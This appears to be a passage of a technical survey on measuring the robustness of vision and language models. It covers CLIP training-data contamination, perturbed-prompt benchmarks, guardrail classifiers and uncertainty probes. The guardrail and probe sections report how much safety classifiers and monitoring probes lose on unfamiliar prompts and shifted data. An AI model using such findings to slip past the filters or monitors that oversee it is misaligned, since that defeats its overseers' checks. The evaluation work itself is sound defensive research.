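| Glitched | 20.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
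| Stickers | 7.0% | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 57.3% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Without any training on these distortions, the best models match or beat the best people. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, people were more accurate than standard networks on almost every distortion. The new results do not fit the claim that vision models break down on anything unfamiliar, even if some of the distortions are less unfamiliar than Li and colleagues intended. The human figures are rough, though, because each student saw only two of the distortions. The "best person" is therefore the best of about six and changes from row to row.

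Models may succeed in ways that wouldn't help in other settings. When stickers hide nearly all of the object, Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. They also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same pictures, using

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of pictures that a model and a person both get right or both get wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right on 60% of the pictures, they would agree on 52% by chance, so agreement on 70% gives a κ of 0.375. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45, where 1 would mean that both got exactly the same pictures right and wrong.

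A training method can also make a distortion familiar to a model when the training images don't contain it. EVA-G learned through masked image modelling, in which the model predicts what belongs in hidden patches of each picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the good results on hidden objects. The results for BEiT-v2, another model trained this way, only partly support this explanation. Its larger version scored 43.8% on stickers, well above ViT-H, but 11.8% on geometric shapes, below the ResNet-50.

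ImageNet-C remains useful for ranking models. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but its images and code are public, so future web datasets could also include them.

### Whether CLIP depends on near-copies of the test images

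Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images from Flickr, then trained one model on those captions and another on the usual class labels for the same images. The caption-trained model was about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models, so training on captions did not explain CLIP's advantage. After testing other possible causes, including training set size, they concluded that the advantage comes almost entirely from a more diverse training distribution.

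That conclusion doesn't explain why the images help. CLIP may learn more general features from varied pictures, or its training data may include pictures much like the test set. For example, 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings with a near-duplicate, but only 35% of those with no close match.

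This difference alone doesn't prove that the matches help, since drawings with many look-alikes online may be typical and easy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the look-alikes and trained again. They measured the similarity *s* of two images by the cosine of the angle between their features in a CLIP model. For each test image *t*, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image *x* that was closer still:

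delete *x* if *s*(*t*, *x*) > max<sub>*z*∈ImageNet</sub> *s*(*t*, *z*) for any test image *t*

After this, no LAION image is more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image is. Like minimal sample distance, this rule depends on the nearest example, not an average. To reduce computation, the researchers started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.

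| Look-alikes removed for | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch images from the pretraining data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to classify only about 14% of the drawings correctly, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points. The look-alikes clearly helped, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

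### Removing every drawing and painting

The rule deletes a drawing of a dog if it resembles a test drawing of a dog, but leaves thousands of drawings of other things, so the model can still learn what drawings look like. The 2023 paper acknowledges this, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) follows it up. It distinguishes sample contamination, where copies of the test images are in the training data, from domain contamination, where the training data contains other images in the same style. The earlier experiment dealt only with sample contamination.

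They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to be cautious, so that about 98% of the images classified as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 set with look-alikes removed still contained more than 11 million renditions.

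Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. One set, LAION-Natural, had only natural images, another was a random sample of LAION-200M, and a third replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several collections of renditions included ordinary photographs. The scores are averages over several test sets of each kind.

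| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not suffer. LAION-Natural also lacks the many ambiguous images in a random sample, which could have caused the drop. The third set controls for this by adding clear renditions, which were enough to restore the accuracy. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio changed little from 4 million to 57 million training images.

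Together, the two studies show that most of CLIP's success with drawings comes from training on drawings, though not necessarily on close matches of the test drawings. Some robustness does carry over from photographs, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A developer who wants a model to handle drawings should still include drawings in the training data, but should not treat the resulting score as evidence of how the model handles styles missing from that data.

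Repeating the experiment for blur or compression would be harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other shifts if people can label a small sample reliably. But blur comes in degrees, which may make labels less reliable, and so many web images are JPEGs that a dataset without compressed images might be too small to train on.

### Comparing effective robustness across training sets

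Effective robustness assumes that the original test set comes from the same source as the training data, and ImageNet doesn't meet that assumption for a model trained on web images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs. Predicting ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy generally made the YFCC models look more robust, while predicting it from accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC mostly made the ImageNet models look more robust.

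A model can look robust when the reference test puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose an ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on web images, a web-trained model scores 60% on ImageNet and 70% on web images, and both score 58% on a shifted test set. If ImageNet-trained models with 60% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 48% on the shifted set, the web-trained model seems to have 10 points of effective robustness. But if web-trained models with 60% accuracy on web images also usually score 48% on the shifted set, the ImageNet-trained model seems to have the same 10-point advantage.

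Shi and colleagues propose using both references. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two original sets, its expected accuracy on the shifted set is

β(*x*, *y*) = expit( *w*<sub>*x*</sub> logit(*x*) + *w*<sub>*y*</sub> logit(*y*) + *b* )

The function expit converts a logit back into an accuracy, and a regression over many models sets the weights *w*<sub>*x*</sub> and *w*<sub>*y*</sub> and the constant *b*. On CIFAR-10.2, models trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust than expected from their CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points more robust than expected from both references. The apparent gains of CLIP models also shrank.

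The correction requires a test set that matches each model's training data, and enough models to fit the regression. Outsiders can't build a matching test set for a model whose training data is secret. Effective robustness measured against ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about whether such a model is more robust than an ImageNet model or was just trained on different images.

### The 2026 suites for vision-language models

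Several new benchmarks test how well vision-language models answer open questions about damaged pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 types of perturbation to questions from two benchmarks. Of these, 42 have three severities and 7 are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models and based their main results on nine.

Slight distortions of a picture's geometry lowered scores much more than severe damage to its appearance, which often had little effect. On MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, scores fell by an average of 1.6 points with severe darkening and 8.1 with the mildest glass blur. Artificially enlarging the picture or stretching it elastically lowered scores by up to 34 points. The drops were smaller on MMMU-Pro, the other benchmark, partly because models could answer many of its questions without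 the picture. Removing the picture altogether lowered scores by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

Not all of these losses are failures of robustness. Turning the picture upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, but it can also change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another. Inverting the colours lowered the score by 10.1 points, but it can change the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car. When the correct answer changes, the transformation no longer counts as a perturbation.

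Saxena and colleagues suggest that geometric distortions do so much harm because most of these models divide a picture into patches, and the distortions disturb the structure inside each patch. Differences in training exposure could produce the same pattern, since noise, poor lighting and compression are common on the web and elastically stretched photographs are presumably rare. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it has no record of which perturbations the models trained on. Saxena and colleagues' advice to train on geometric distortions is sensible, but those distortions would then no longer be held out.

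Rehman and Shafique (2026) included newer commercial models in *BRUCE*, which blurred, rotated, cropped and reduced the contrast of pictures in chemistry and mathematics questions. On one set of chemistry questions, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.3% for GPT-4.1, from 58.0% to 53.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 58.5% to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures deserve caution because, on a harder set, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the undamaged questions right but 13.6% right when part of the picture was missing. Rehman and Shafique reject a software error as the cause, since the result recurred in repeated runs. But repeated runs would also repeat a mistake in how the program reads answers, which seems a likelier explanation than the model doing better with less of the picture. All four perturbations are also common in ordinary photographs and scans, so the results are little evidence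 of how models handle unfamiliar ones.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, which adds true but irrelevant information, such as an extra label or figure, to 506 pictures without changing the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a net loss of about 18 answers, and GPT-4o's fell from 76.7% to 69.2%. GPT-5 mentioned the distraction in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial models tested in these suites and may well score higher.

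One advantage of Distract-Bench for studying exposure is that Sun and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with five models that other developers had made from it by training it to reason at length. All six share the same pretraining, so they had the same exposure to blur and noise up to that point. Under 20 ordinary corruptions, the five kept about as much of their accuracy as the original. With distractions, they kept 84 to 90% of their accuracy, compared with 92% for the original. The later training had apparently made them more likely to use irrelevant details. To find out what exposure in pretraining does, researchers would need vision-language models that differ in little besides their pretraining images, as the CLIP models trained with and without renditions did. Training such vision-language models costs far more than testing existing ones.

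## Held-out perturbations for language models

Developers can build the same four sets for a language model by altering prompts instead of photographs. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its developers have trained it to give the same answer under several wordings of the instruction.

| Set | Task and examples | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reviews kept out of training | None |
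| Perturbed | The same reviews | Wordings that training covered |
| Hold-out | The same reviews | Wordings kept out of training, or another kind of alteration, such as typing errors |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Another task or subject, such as questions about medical abstracts | None |

The two options for the hold-out set differ a lot in difficulty. A new wording of the same instruction resembles the wordings in training, much as speckle noise resembles shot noise. Typing errors are a different kind of perturbation from those used in this stage of training, although pretraining on web text will have included plenty of them.

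### Whether the meaning survives

A tiny edit to a text can change the correct answer, whereas blur damages a photograph gradually and a person can usually see when its subject has become unrecognisable. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) shows how two programs alter an instruction that begins "Evaluate the sentiment". One edits letters and produces "Evaluane the sentiment", which anyone can still read. The other replaces words with similar ones and produces "Estimating the emotion", which is arguably a different task.

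Agrawal and colleagues also measured how similar each altered instruction was to the original by comparing another language model's numerical representations of the two texts. Accuracy fell more when the altered instruction was less similar to the original, with a correlation of −0.70 for letter edits and −0.55 for word replacements. Some of the drop may therefore come from models responding sensibly to a different instruction, although heavily damaged instructions are also harder to read.

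*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, includes the most thorough check of whether alterations preserve meaning. An alteration passes if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. Three experts judged samples of the four riskiest alterations (typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words), and a language model judged 2,400 altered questions. The model found only five failures. In some of them, the alteration had damaged a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted an "of" that connected two quantities.

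Their figure of 99.8% preserved meaning is probably too high, because it comes from the model's own judgments. The model and the experts agreed on 94% of the samples that both judged. If the model flagged almost none of those samples either, the experts must have considered most of the remaining 6% damaged. That would matter, because even typing errors, among the most harmful of the four perturbations, lowered the tested models' accuracy by only 4 to 9 points. The typing-error program also alters about half of the words by default, and without human scores on the altered questions, it's hard to know how much accuracy a careful reader would lose.

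Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, used a much weaker check. They found no significant difference between the word frequencies of the original and altered questions. But they had first removed common function words, and most lists of such words include "not". Even with those words left in, shuffling a sentence would not change its word frequencies.

Some of the alterations in LANTERN change the correct answer or the instruction, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here. In one version, "None of these" replaces the correct option and becomes the new correct answer. In another, the model is told to give four responses instead of two. These are fair tests of reasoning and instruction following, but a lower score on them doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording.

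Whether an alteration is harmless can also depend on who or what reads the output. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming exercises, models copied the stray spaces into their code, and the code no longer ran, even though a person reading it would have ignored the spaces.

### Sensitivity without training

Brittlebench and LANTERN only measure how much performance existing models lose when prompts change. Neither trains a model to be robust or has a list of the alterations each model was trained on, so their scores can't be assigned to the perturbed set or the hold-out set.

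Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for five of the models when the prompt contains no worked examples. "Padding" means five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks on each side of the text, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
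|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst alteration in its group, so a typical alteration does less harm. Word-level edits hurt every model, even though typing errors are common in web text, so exposure to a kind of alteration during pretraining evidently isn't enough to make a model immune to it. Padding mostly hurts the open-weight models. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, which may have been easier than human-written ones because they use more standard language. Both commercial models now have successors.

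Average accuracy can hide how often a model changes its answer. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in correctness into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let *D* be the question and let *P* be the alteration. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var<sub>*D*</sub>( E<sub>*P*</sub>[*Y* | *D*] ) + E<sub>*D*</sub>[ Var<sub>*P*</sub>(*Y* | *D*) ]

The first term is large when some questions are hard however they are worded. The second is large when answers to the same question change between right and wrong as its wording changes. Suppose two models each answer four questions in four wordings. The first model gets three questions right in every wording and the fourth wrong in every wording. The second gets each question right in three of its four wordings. Both are 75% accurate, but the first model's variation is all in the first term, and the second model's is all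 in the second term.

The second term accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run with the same prompt.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be minor, since a swap between two nearly tied models counts. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave a rank correlation with the original order of between 0.63 and 0.67, while extra spaces around punctuation gave 0.91.

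Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on text in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the words had typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell as the share of damaged words rose, by as much as 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no clear pattern, perhaps because small models score only slightly above guessing, so their accuracy has little room to fall. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models did badly because their training data was largely clean synthetic text, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

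### Training on some wordings and testing on others

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained for robustness, and it carried over to wordings kept out of training. Their method, which doesn't require correct answers for the training examples, puts each example into *V* templates (different wordings of the same task) and collects the model's answers. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer serves as the label. Otherwise the method skips the example.

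Training then minimises a loss with three parts:

*L* = *λ* · (1/*V*) Σ<sub>*v*</sub> ℓ<sub>*v*</sub> + *w* · (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> KL(*q*<sub>*s*</sub> ‖ *q̄*<sub>*T*</sub>) + *β* · JSD(*T*)

The first part raises the probability of the majority answer under every template by lowering ℓ<sub>*v*</sub>, the negative log-likelihood of that answer under template *v*. *T* is the group of templates that gave the majority answer most confidently, and *S* is the rest. The second part pulls the model's output distribution *q*<sub>*s*</sub> for each template in *S* towards the average distribution for *T*. The third part reduces disagreement within *T*. If all the templates confidently agree, the second part drops out.

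The main measure of success is agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. If *n*<sub>*c*</sub> templates give answer *c*, agreement on that example is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *n*<sub>*c*</sub>(*n*<sub>*c*</sub> − 1) / (*V*(*V* − 1))

With ten templates, seven answers of "yes" and three of "no" give (42 + 6) / 90, or 53%.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on each of 11 datasets. On the same templates, average agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and average F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Most of the gain came from the majority vote, since the first part of the loss alone raised F1 by 8.4 points, compared with 8.9 for all three parts.

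Agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The majority answer was often wrong on this task, and the training made the model give it more consistently. Developers who report agreement should also report accuracy.

Hejabi and colleagues ran the hold-out test on four datasets in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on five of RTE's ten templates and tested on the other five. The three ANLI datasets have 15 templates each, and they trained on five or ten of these and tested on the last five. Both F1 and agreement on the held-out templates improved over the untrained model. Training on more templates usually helped further, although results on one ANLI dataset dipped slightly at ten. Those results improved at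 15, but training then included the held-out templates, so the result at 15 is a perturbed score.

This design includes the three models needed to calculate carry-over: an untrained baseline, a model trained on ten templates with other wordings, and a model trained on 15 templates that include the held-out wordings. Hejabi and colleagues show these results only in a graph, so the exact fraction is hard to recover.

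They also tested each trained model on the other datasets, which have their own templates. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose in 74 and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. Training on COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, raised F1 on the other ten datasets by an average of 11.8 points. Robustness to COPA's wordings can hardly explain gains on other datasets, so the model may have learned something broader, such as how to choose among listed options. The original model did this badly under some templates.

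The result is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of perturbations. All the templates are tidy instructions from one public collection, and Hejabi and colleagues did not test typing errors or changed words. They describe an earlier method, by Yan and colleagues in 2024, that trained models on paraphrases and tested them on typing errors, word substitutions, random text and other languages. It was 2.5% more accurate on average than ordinary instruction training. This test is closer to holding out a whole category, and the gain was modest, though measured on a different scale.

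### Repairing damaged instructions

Agrawal and colleagues compared ways to protect two models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, from damaged instructions on three classification tasks. For each instruction, a program searched for the most harmful letter edits or word replacements, so the results are close to a worst case. The reported metric is the share of the original accuracy lost, 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction / accuracy with the original).

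| Remedy | Loss with letter edits | Loss with word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The unmodified model repairs the instruction first | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| A fine-tuned model repairs it first | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Training aligns internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |

The last two remedies train on 2,900 pairs of damaged and undamaged texts from two public collections, AdvGLUE and PromptBench. The test instructions also come from PromptBench, and Agrawal and colleagues chose the two kinds of damage because they had been especially harmful in the PromptBench study. The trained remedies' results are therefore more like perturbed scores than hold-out scores.

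The unmodified model repairs letter edits better than the fine-tuned model, presumably because it could already correct spelling. Fine-tuning helped only with word replacements, where it cut the remaining loss from 12.5% to 7.2%. To find out whether that gain is general, one would need to fine-tune without any word replacements and test again.

### Classifiers that screen prompts

Many companies screen a language model's prompts with a guardrail, a separate classifier that tries to recognise and block harmful ones. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, tested 15 such defences on two groups of datasets. They divided 18 datasets into training and test examples, and kept nine others out of training and validation. They also removed duplicates within and across datasets. The nine differ from the 18 in source, subject and style at once, so they make an OOD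 set rather than a hold-out set.

The division matters only for the four classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues trained themselves. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published recall and precision.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught, familiar datasets | Harmful prompts caught, unseen datasets | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
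| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Accuracy is misleading here. The random forest's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9% on the unseen datasets, although it caught far fewer of the harmful prompts. Harmful prompts make up 16% of the familiar test set but only 3.5% of the unseen one, where a classifier that blocked nothing would be 96.5% accurate. Precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, can make a classifier look worse than it is, because it falls when harmful prompts become rarer even if the classifier works as well as before. DeBERTa's precision fell from 98% to 53%. With an unchanged false-alarm rate it would have been about 89%, so most of the fall is a real deterioration.

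The other 11 defences are a rough baseline for difficulty, since Zizzo and colleagues did not train them on either group. One has identical results for both groups, presumably through a copying error. Of the remaining ten, seven caught a smaller share of harmful prompts on the unseen datasets and three a larger share, with a median change of about −9 points. The four trained classifiers lost between 5 and 22 points, and DeBERTa's loss of 5 was smaller than the median loss among the ten. Much of the classifiers' loss may therefore come from harder prompts, but the ten defences vary too much for a precise comparison.

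*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a larger drop, with one classifier's accuracy falling from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

Chance can't explain a gap of 57 points, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points. The harmless prompts in the public set can't explain it either, because the classifier also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

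Harder prompts probably explain much of the drop. Two other classifiers with high public scores also fell, from 87.1% to 41.5% and from 84.8% to 46.9%. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges that this may have favoured kinds of prompts expected to succeed. Some of the prompts may also be borderline, although the annotators agreed closely on the labels.

The classifier may also have trained on the public prompts. Such contamination would explain why the classifier with the best public score had the largest drop. But all three strong classifiers could have trained on the same public collections, so comparing them can't separate contamination from difficulty, and Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven. A better test would run a baseline classifier whose training data is known on new prompts matched in difficulty to the public ones. Until someone does that, the 91.0% is weak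 evidence of how the classifier handles new prompts, and the 33.8% describes its performance on one author's set of them.

### Probes under stronger shifts

Developers can also monitor a language model with an uncertainty probe, a small model that reads the language model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is reliable. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) reviews earlier papers that tested such probes. It reports that 54% of them tested only one type of shift and that no two used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets. If one probe is reported to be robust and another is not, the difference may therefore be due to the choice of test.

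Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes, with the number of training examples fixed at 1,800 in the main experiments, and varied how far the training data was from the test data. Their score is the prediction-rejection ratio. One discards the answers that the probe trusts least, a few at a time, and records the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve, AUC, then gives

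PRR = (AUC<sub>probe</sub> − AUC<sub>random</sub>) / (AUC<sub>perfect</sub> − AUC<sub>random</sub>)

A score of 1 means that the probe always discards the worst answers first, and 0 means that it does no better than discarding at random. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets with short answers:

| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | Model's own probability |
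|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column is the probability that the language model gave to its own answer. It requires no training, so a change of training data can't make it worse. Only one of the 11 trained methods, the hybrid, beat it in any shifted setting, and only narrowly. The hybrid combines a probe with this same probability. It would look very robust if it were tested only on the second row, but on the third it is worse than random.

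The rows are meant to run from the mildest shift to the strongest, but the scores don't fall steadily. The middle-layer probe did better after training on several datasets from a different task than on one from the same task. The variety of the training data may matter as much as its distance from the test data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix several such factors.

Some design choices barely change a probe's score on familiar data but change it a lot under a shift. For example, a probe can use the average of the activations over all the words of an answer or only the activations for the last word. Averaged over two language models and three datasets, the averaging probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and the last-word probe scored 0.57, but after training on a different task they scored 0.25 and 0.09.

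On datasets with longer answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 under the four shifts. These scores use an automatic measure of factual consistency to grade answers for both training and testing, and the drop depends partly on that choice. On PubmedQA, a set of medical questions, Stacey and colleagues also used a language model as the grader for both training and testing. With that grader, the probe scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 after training on the nine other datasets, and 0.46 after training on a different task.

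Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that relies less on the probe for examples further from the probe's training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 under the mildest shift and 0.57 under the three stronger shifts. The model's own probability also scores 0.57, so under the stronger shifts the hybrid works by leaving out the probe. On long answers, the model's own probability is no better than chance, so relying on it instead doesn't help.

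## From validation scores to performance in deployment

A developer can build and score all four sets honestly and still misjudge how well a model will work in deployment. The scores measure its accuracy under conditions the developer chose. Performance in deployment also depends on how often each condition occurs, conditions nobody tested, and what people do with the model's answers.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

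Divide the inputs that a deployed model receives into conditions, such as clean photographs and blurred ones, so that every input belongs to exactly one. If condition *k* makes up a share *w*<sub>*k*</sub> of the inputs, and the model's accuracy on it is *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, then

deployed accuracy = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub>

The table applies this to the invented model, which scored 90% on the original set, 84% on the perturbed set and 66% on the hold-out set.

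| Clean inputs | Familiar perturbations | Unfamiliar perturbations | Deployed accuracy | Errors per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 88.2% | 118 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 85.5% | 145 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 82.8% | 172 |
| A third | A third | A third | 80.0% | 200 |

The model is the same in every row. If half of the altered inputs are unfamiliar, it makes about 23% more errors than if all are familiar.

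A benchmark average is also a weighted sum, but its weights aren't based on measurements. ImageNet-C gives each combination of corruption type and severity a weight of 1/75, so the strongest fog counts for 1.3% of the score. That weight is far too high for a warehouse camera and perhaps too low for a camera on a coastal road.

Wrong weights are only part of the problem, because a model's accuracy under a condition may also differ between the test and real use. If the developer assumed weights *v*<sub>*k*</sub> and measured scores *b*<sub>*k*</sub>, the error in the forecast is

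Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − Σ *v*<sub>*k*</sub>*b*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ (*w*<sub>*k*</sub> − *v*<sub>*k*</sub>)*b*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *b*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Suppose the developer forecast 88.2% accuracy, assuming no unfamiliar perturbations. In deployment, 15% of inputs have such perturbations, and accuracy on clean inputs is 86% instead of 90% because the cameras are different. Overall accuracy is then 82.7%, which is 5.5 points below the forecast. Incorrect assumptions about how often each condition occurs account for 2.7 points, and the lower accuracy on clean inputs accounts for the other 2.8. Counting how often each condition occurs in deployment would have corrected only the 2.7-point error.

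### Perturbations in combination

Test sets usually apply one alteration at a time, but a photograph taken from a moving car at night may be dark, noisy and blurred all at once. To show how much this can matter, researchers trained a network to choose a steering angle from a car's camera images, including copies with blur, noise, lens distortion, or changes to colour and brightness, then tested it on six random mixtures of all these changes.

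Results at nearby strengths suggest that the network would have been about 87% accurate or better on each perturbation in two mixtures if that perturbation had been applied alone. It was 73.4% accurate on one mixture and 83.3% accurate on the other. The scores on single perturbations did not indicate this difference.

The mixtures were also harder for the network than types of perturbation that were absent from its training data. Its average accuracy was 74.6% on the six mixtures and 82.9% on seven unseen types, including snow, frost and motion blur. The two groups weren't matched for strength, and three mixtures had stronger blur than any in training, but accuracy on the other three still averaged only about 76%. A hold-out set of single perturbations can therefore overestimate accuracy in deployment, even when the training data included every type of perturbation that occurs there.

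Fifteen corruption types form 105 pairs and 455 triples, before counting severities, so nobody can test every combination. It makes more sense to find out which combinations occur in deployment and sample those.

A recent medical test also combined perturbations. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between models that look for 30 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. For an additional test, the organisers enlarged or shrank each image by 10%, moved it by 10% along each axis, and added noise to about half of the images. Mean average precision, which is highest when a model ranks the images with each finding above those without it, fell from 0.585 to 0.529 for the best model. The test doesn't show which alteration caused the drop. Some of the drop may not be a failure of robustness, since moving an X-ray that far could push a finding near the edge out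 of the picture.

### New hospitals and new patients

Camelyon17-WILDS, the dataset on which models' accuracy at a new hospital varied so widely, contains images of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. *WILDS* (2020) keeps whole hospitals out of training because developers often train medical models on data from a few hospitals and then deploy them at many others.

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at the new hospital still varied a lot after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so luck in a single run doesn't explain the variation. They attribute the difference between the hospitals' images largely to staining and imaging methods, but this doesn't establish why a particular model failed. They also suggest that similarity between images from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the variation. Scanning the same slides on two hospitals' equipment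 would help separate the causes.

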